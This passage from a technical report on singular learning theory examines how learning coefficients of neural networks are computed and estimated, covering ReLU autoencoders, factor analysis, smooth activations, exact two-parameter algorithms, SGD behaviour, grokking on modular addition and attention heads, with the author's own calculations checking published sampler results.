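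Even a measured slope of 50 would not prove that the ReLU networks have the same λ as linear ones. For example, a network with one input, one output and two hidden units can be trained to return its input. Without activations or biases, the only requirement is that the overall slope be 1, so λ = 1/2. In a ReLU network, one unit may handle the positive inputs and the other the negative ones. The slope must then be 1 on each side separately, which makes two requirements, and the LLC is 1. If biases keep every unit active on all the data, the network is linear there, and kinks outside the data do not affect the loss. The LLC of a ReLU autoencoder therefore depends on which perfect fit training finds.

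Above rank 64, these networks cannot perfectly fit the whole data distribution. Far from the origin, a ReLU unit that is active at z is inactive at −z. At rank r, a layer needs at least r active units near each of these points to reproduce the data there, so it needs at least 2r units in total, and the hidden layers have 128. Biases can keep the units active over nearly all of the data, which makes the loss arbitrarily small, but it reaches zero only for a finite sample (own argument). At high rank, the networks therefore depart from the realisable setting in which the linear benchmark holds.

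The sampling settings raise a separate doubt. Lakkapragada used a step size of 0.00001 for the autoencoders, a hundredth of the value for the linear networks, and again took 2,000 steps. By the rule for short runs, stopping this early has roughly the same effect as adding 50 to a penalty of 1. With n = 500, a direction then needs a curvature of about 0.6 to contribute half of its full 0.5. A direction with curvature 0.1 contributes 0.07, whereas it would have contributed 0.44 in the linear-network experiment (own calculations). A network with four weight matrices probably has many directions of low curvature, but nobody has measured them here.

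If a sampling run is too short for most directions to reach equilibrium, its result is approximately proportional to the sum of the curvatures and doesn't measure λ. Steep directions therefore count for more than shallow ones. For a two-matrix linear autoencoder whose A has perpendicular columns of length 1 and whose weights are split evenly between encoder and decoder, this sum is dr + r². A straight line fitted to the sum against rank r would have an R² of 0.98 (own calculation), so the result can grow almost linearly with rank even if the sampler is far from equilibrium.

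The most useful control would be to remove the activations and repeat the procedure. If the linear version gave 50r + 50 with the same data and settings, the sampler would be adequate at least for that loss, and any difference in the ReLU version would come from the activations. If it gave another slope, the ReLU slope would be weak evidence about λ. Both versions should also be run for longer to see whether the slope keeps rising.

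### Exact coefficients for factor analysis

Factor analysis is a probabilistic relative of the linear autoencoder, and mathematicians have recently solved it exactly. It describes d observed variables as

x = Λf + noise,

where f contains a few independent standard normal factors and the d × H matrix Λ holds their loadings. The noise is independent across variables, with a separate unknown variance for each. An autoencoder learns to reproduce each sample, whereas factor analysis learns the covariance matrix of the whole distribution.

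Let H be the number of factors in the model and r the number that generated the data. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* proves that for typical loadings

λ = [d(H + 2) + r(d − H + 1)]/4, with m = 1.

When H = r, this is half the dimension of the model. The model has dr loadings and d noise variances, but rotating the factors doesn't change the covariance matrix, which removes r(r − 1)/2 dimensions. With enough factors, the model can represent every nearby covariance matrix, and λ stays at d(d + 1)/4. For d = 100, this takes at least 87 factors (own calculation).

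When H exceeds r, the formula can be rearranged (this report's own step) as half the dimension of the r-factor model plus (d − r)(H − r)/4. Each effective spare loading therefore adds 1/4, whereas a regular parameter would add 1/2. Spare loadings affect the covariances only through products of two loadings, so the loss rises with their fourth power.

The growth law again depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. The table gives values for d = 100 (own calculation).

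| True rank or number of factors r | Linear autoencoder | Factor analysis, H = r | Factor analysis, H = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 1312.75 |
| 10 | 500 | 527.5 | 1427.5 |
| 25 | 1250 | 1150 | 1618.75 |
| 50 | 2500 | 1937.5 | 1937.5 |

λ flattens as r increases if the model grows with the data. If the model always has 50 factors, λ is exactly linear in r, with a slope of 12.75, even though the model is singular whenever r is below 50. In the low-rank linear network, λ is quadratic in r in both designs.

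Factor analysis also has a kind of degeneracy that linear networks lack. When one factor is fitted to 100 independent variables, a perfect fit allows at most one nonzero loading, so the set of perfect fits has codimension 199. Half the codimension gives the exact λ for linear networks, but here it gives 99.5, about a third higher than the exact λ of 75. The LLC is 99.5 where one loading is nonzero and 75 where all of them are zero (own calculation from the paper's formulas).

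In factor analysis, the number of factors does not always determine λ. For the one-factor model, *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* proves that some special covariance matrices have a smaller λ than the general formula gives. In a linear network, any two true maps of the same rank have the same λ, because one can rotate the inputs and outputs freely. Factor analysis doesn't allow such rotations, since the noise has to stay independent across the observed variables. A benchmark based on factor analysis would therefore have to control the pattern of the loadings as well as the number of factors.

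## Whether the results carry over to nonlinear and gradient-trained networks

The networks people use have activation functions and are trained by gradient descent, and the simple families mostly leave out both features. Activation functions change λ, and mathematicians know its value for only a few kinds of nonlinear network. Gradient descent doesn't change λ, but it may end at weights that are improbable under the posterior.

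### ReLU networks with one hidden layer

A ReLU unit is linear wherever it is active. In 2025 Aoyagi used this to reduce ReLU networks with one hidden layer to linear ones. She groups the hidden units that are active on the same inputs. Each group acts as a linear network with two weight matrices and the bias as an extra input, and λ is the sum of the groups' coefficients. A unit adds nothing to λ if it is inactive on all the data and stays inactive after any small change to the weights.

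The grouping makes a large difference. The table shows the formula's values for a network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and 100 outputs, in which every unit is needed (own calculation). Half the parameter count is 5025.

| Hidden units active on the same inputs | λ |
|---|---|
| All 50 | 3775 |
| 25 pairs | 4975 |
| None | 5000 |

Changing one ReLU unit's weights can offset a change in another's only if both units are active on the same inputs. Otherwise, the only way to change the weights without changing the output is to scale up a unit's incoming weights and scale down its outgoing ones. A ReLU network in which no two units are active on the same set of inputs is therefore almost regular, and an estimator that counts only parameters would be only 0.5% off. A useful ReLU benchmark would need units that share their active region.

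The sum is correct only if the data determine each group's output separately. Suppose a network with one input must return that input. One unit is active everywhere, and two others switch at the same point, one active to its right and the other to its left. The data determine a slope and an intercept on each side, which is four numbers, so the LLC is 2. Adding up three separate groups gives 3 (own calculation). The grouping also fails when a unit's incoming weights and bias are all zero, because arbitrarily small changes can then make it active on different inputs.

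Aoyagi also treats the softmax function, which turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities. Only the differences between outputs matter, so λ is the same as for a network with one fewer output. She suggests using exact coefficients to check numerical computations, but her ReLU formula covers networks with one hidden layer, and Lakkapragada's autoencoders have three.

### Smooth activation functions

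For smooth activations, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* bounds the LLC at fits where the spare hidden units have zero incoming and outgoing weights. "Three-layer" counts the input and output layers, so these networks also have one hidden layer. An earlier bound from the same line of work applied only where the perfect fits form a smooth surface, and it was far too high in some cases where the coefficient is known.

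With one input and one output, the network computes a sum of terms aᵢσ(bᵢx), where σ is the activation function. If the true map is zero, matching it requires the sum of aᵢbᵢ^s to be zero for each power s that occurs in the power series of σ. When the bᵢ are small, the conditions for high powers are already nearly satisfied, so they add less to the LLC.

The paper turns this into a counting rule. With H spare units, one adds up the powers s, smallest first, until the total reaches H or H powers have been counted. If the last power would take the total past H, only the fraction that fits is counted. The bound is half the number of powers counted. For 100 spare tanh units, the powers are 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the first ten add up to exactly 100, so the bound is 5. The table gives the bound for other activations (own calculation).

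| Activation | Powers in its expansion | LLC with 100 units, all weights zero |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0.5 |
| tanh | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 5 |
| Swish, x/(1 + e^−x) | 1, 2, 4, 6, … | at most 5.225 |
| e^x − 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 6.82 |

The values without "at most" agree with known exact results. All of them are far below 100, half the parameter count. They also show why singular points matter. A network of 100 tanh units fits just as well if its outgoing weights are zero and its incoming weights all have different nonzero sizes, but its LLC is then 50 (own calculation).

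If the true network has at least one hidden unit, spare units can copy the incoming weights of a true unit while their own outgoing weights stay at zero. This sometimes gives a lower bound than switching the spare units off. For tanh with one input and one output, copying gives a bound at least as low as switching off does for up to nine spare units, and switching off gives a lower bound for ten or more.

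With more inputs, the bound can be too high. For two 100 × 100 matrices and a zero map, it gives 5000, while the exact value is 3750. The bound also requires the products of the inputs to be linearly independent, and they may not be when the inputs take only a few discrete values, as in modular addition.

An estimate well above an upper bound must be wrong, but one below it may be right or wrong. An upper bound therefore can't reveal underestimates, which make up most of the known failures of samplers at very degenerate points. The exact values for one input can expose errors in both directions. It would be sensible to start with a few hidden units, because with 100 tanh units the coefficient depends on distinguishing powers up to x¹⁹. These powers are nearly collinear on a bounded interval, so the ideal estimator would probably miss many of them, as it does in polynomial regression.

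### Exact values for two parameters

The algorithm that Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues published in August 2026 avoids such bounds by restricting itself to two parameters. It finds the LLC at a given optimum, which one first moves to the origin. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write the network's output as a polynomial in its inputs, and add up the squares of the coefficients. Near the optimum this sum lies between two positive multiples of the excess loss, so it has the same λ.
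2. Plot each term w₁^a w₂^b of the sum as a point (a, b). Shade everything above and to the right of the points, and fill in the region to make it convex. The diagonal enters the region at some point (δ, δ).
3. Read the terms along each edge of the region as a polynomial in one variable. If none has a real root that repeats more than δ times, then λ = 1/δ.
4. Otherwise, use the repeated root to shift one parameter by a multiple of a power of the other, and return to step 2.

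For w₁²w₂⁴, the shaded region starts at (2, 4) and the diagonal enters it at (4, 4), which gives the correct λ = 1/4. For (w₁ − w₂)², the diagonal enters at (1, 1), which would suggest λ = 1. But the edge polynomial has a double root, so the algorithm replaces w₂ with w₂ + w₁. The loss becomes w₂², the diagonal enters at (2, 2), and λ = 1/2.

Mathematicians have known this method since the 1970s, but on some losses the shifts never end. The new result limits how many shifts are needed. For ((1 − w₁)w₂ − w₁)², each shift removes one term of the infinite series w₁ + w₁² + w₁³ + …, but fewer than five shifts are enough for the algorithm to get λ = 1/2 from the double root (own example).

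In the polynomial networks that Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used as an example, every layer has the weight matrix with rows (w₁ + w₂, w₁²) and (w₁², w₂²). With one layer, the sum of the squared entries is (w₁ + w₂)² + 2w₁⁴ + w₂⁴. The first term contributes 1/2 to λ. Where that term is zero, w₂ = −w₁, so the other terms sum to 3w₁⁴ and contribute 1/4. This gives λ = 3/4, which matches the algorithm's result.

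These networks would make good test cases because their loss can be much flatter than that of any linear network at a typical fit. The existing comparison, in which the SGLD estimates came out too low, is not a fair test because the chains were too short. They took 10,000 steps of size 0.00001, so a weight that moved freely would have spread by only about 0.3. At that distance, the output of the five-layer network is still practically zero for inputs of size 1 (own calculation). The short runs therefore probably explain much of the shortfall in deeper networks, and longer runs would show how much of it has another cause.

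Exact computation was also fast for shallow networks. With three layers and squaring activations, it took 0.3 seconds, compared with about seven minutes for SGLD. With four layers and cubing activations, it took 20 minutes, compared with eight for SGLD, though on different hardware.

One can apply the method to a larger trained network by freezing all but two weights, computing the exact coefficient for those two, and running the sampler on the same pair. This requires a polynomial with the same λ as the loss as a function of those two weights, which Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues don't know how to find for networks in general. It also tests only the sampler, since the coefficient for two weights gives little information about the LLC of the whole network.

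### Where gradient descent ends up

All these coefficients describe how the Bayesian posterior spreads over the weights, but most networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient on small random batches of data.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) gives the usual reason for expecting SGD to agree with the Bayesian posterior. Choosing batches at random adds noise to each step. If this noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point in weight space, SGD behaves like Langevin sampling, and its weights follow a posterior whose temperature rises with the step size and falls with the batch size.

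That assumption fails near degenerate minima. An example is the network y = abx with a true slope of zero and noisy data. At a = b = 0, the gradient is zero on every batch, so SGD never leaves. At a point with b = 0 and a not zero, the gradient noise moves b but not a, even though the loss is flat along a. SGLD adds noise of equal strength to both weights, so it would move along the flat direction (own calculation).

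Guillaume Corlouer and Nicolas Macé studied the effect experimentally in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (2024). They ran SGD many times on one- and two-parameter losses whose minima differ in degeneracy, and compared the distribution of end points with the posterior at low temperature, which corresponds to a large sample. SGD converged more slowly to more degenerate points. It escaped along nondegenerate directions if there were any, and got stuck if there were none. They attribute this to the noise near a minimum, which in these models is proportional to the curvature and so shrinks fastest in the flattest directions.

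SGD's end points sometimes concentrated differently from the posterior, depending on the learning rate, the number of degenerate directions and the degree of degeneracy. SGD can get stuck at degenerate minima because it has little noise there, whereas the posterior concentrates near them because of their volume. A minimum's lower LLC therefore doesn't guarantee that SGD will end there. These losses had only one or two parameters, so we can't tell from them how often SGD and the posterior differ in large networks, where SGD has many more directions of escape.

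### Modular addition

Modular addition, in which a network receives two numbers below a modulus p and must return the remainder when their sum is divided by p, provides a test on a real learning task. Panickssery and Vaintrob found that the estimated LLC grows linearly with p in networks that generalise. On its own, this is weak evidence about degeneracy, because the inputs and outputs are usually vectors of length p, so the parameter count also grows linearly with p if the hidden layers stay the same size.

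Cullen and colleagues study the same task to explain grokking. They propose that SGD first reaches a basin (a region of low training loss) where the network memorises the data and the LLC is high, and later moves to one where the network generalises and the LLC is lower. Their network has 2p inputs, K hidden units that square their input, p outputs and no biases. They derive some learning coefficients and estimate others, but the derivations and the estimates support different conclusions.

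For the late stage, they derive λ = K(3p − 1)/2. Each hidden unit has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights, but one direction does not count because scaling the incoming weights can offset scaling the outgoing ones. For the memorising stage, they freeze the hidden weights and obtain λ = pr/2, where r ≤ K is the number of independent hidden features. The table gives the values for their standard setting of p = 53 and K = 1024 (own calculation).

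| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Derived λ, memorising, hidden weights frozen | 27,136 |
| Derived λ, generalising | 80,896 |
| Half the parameter count | 81,408 |

These formulas give the generalising basin the higher coefficient, whereas the explanation of grokking requires it to have the lower one. The comparison is also uneven, because the first value leaves out all variation in the hidden weights. Cullen and colleagues note that the late-stage value would be lower if fewer than K units were effectively in use. The order would reverse only if at most 343 of the 1,024 units were effective (own calculation), and they don't report how many were. In linear networks, spare units also add to λ, and the adjusted formula leaves out any such contribution.

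The late-stage formula also assumes that any two different quadratic functions give different losses. This can fail on modular addition, which has only 53² = 2,809 possible inputs. The training set contains 40% of them, about 1,123 pairs with 53 outputs each, or about 59,500 outputs in total. At a perfect fit, if the optima form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically away from it, the training loss can constrain at most that many directions, so the LLC is below 30,000. The formula exceeds this limit once K is above about 376 (own calculation). Cullen and colleagues call the formula a generic reference value that trained networks may not reach.

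Their measurements show that the final LLC grows linearly in both p and K. But the derived λ is within 1% of half the parameter count, so this growth cannot distinguish their theory from parameter counting. The absolute values of the estimates would be more informative, but they depend on the sampler. When they varied the localisation strength γ and the step size on a single trained network, the estimates changed by orders of magnitude. They therefore keep the settings fixed and interpret only relative differences. With their settings (nβ = 30, γ = 5 and 700 steps of size 0.0001), a direction with curvature below about 0.7 contributes less than half of what it should to the estimate (own calculation).

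Tracking the estimate during training gives better evidence for a change of basin. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimated LLC rose to a peak after the network had memorised the training data, then fell while validation accuracy climbed. The estimate uses only training data, so it contains no direct information about validation accuracy. Panickssery and Vaintrob had reported a similar pattern.

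Cullen and colleagues also tracked the total curvature of the loss, which takes less computation to estimate. It rose and fell with the LLC until the end of grokking, so until then the sampler added little information. Afterwards the LLC estimate kept falling to a plateau while the total curvature rose. A sampler too far from equilibrium would have returned something close to the total curvature, so this divergence suggests that the LLC estimate contains information about degeneracy. The curvature may have become concentrated in fewer directions.

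The pattern is consistent with a move to a more degenerate region, but it doesn't show that degeneracy caused the move. The free-energy argument compares two basins as the sample grows, and a network that has memorised its training pairs no longer fits once new pairs are added. But during grokking the dataset stays fixed and only training time increases. Higher learning rates went with a lower peak in the LLC and a shorter delay before generalisation. Cullen and colleagues present this link as an interpretation, not a derivation from the theory.

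### Attention heads

After testing their samplers on linear networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland used them on a small language model to estimate the LLC of individual attention heads, which let a transformer combine information from different positions in a text. Nobody knows the correct values for these heads, so they could judge only how stable the estimates were. RMSPropSGLD gave more stable estimates than plain SGLD.

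Stability is useful for comparing heads or following one head through training, since an unstable estimate can hide a real change, but it doesn't establish accuracy. RMSPropSGLD steadily overestimated the LLC at generic optima of linear networks, and if it did the same for attention heads, the results would look just as they do now.

Checking the estimates against known values would require a smaller piece of the model. Estimating the LLC of one head already means holding the weights outside it fixed. If all but two of the head's weights were also frozen, the problem would be small enough for the exact algorithm, provided someone could find a suitable polynomial for the loss. If a sampler failed on such pairs of weights, its estimate for the whole head would be hard to trust.
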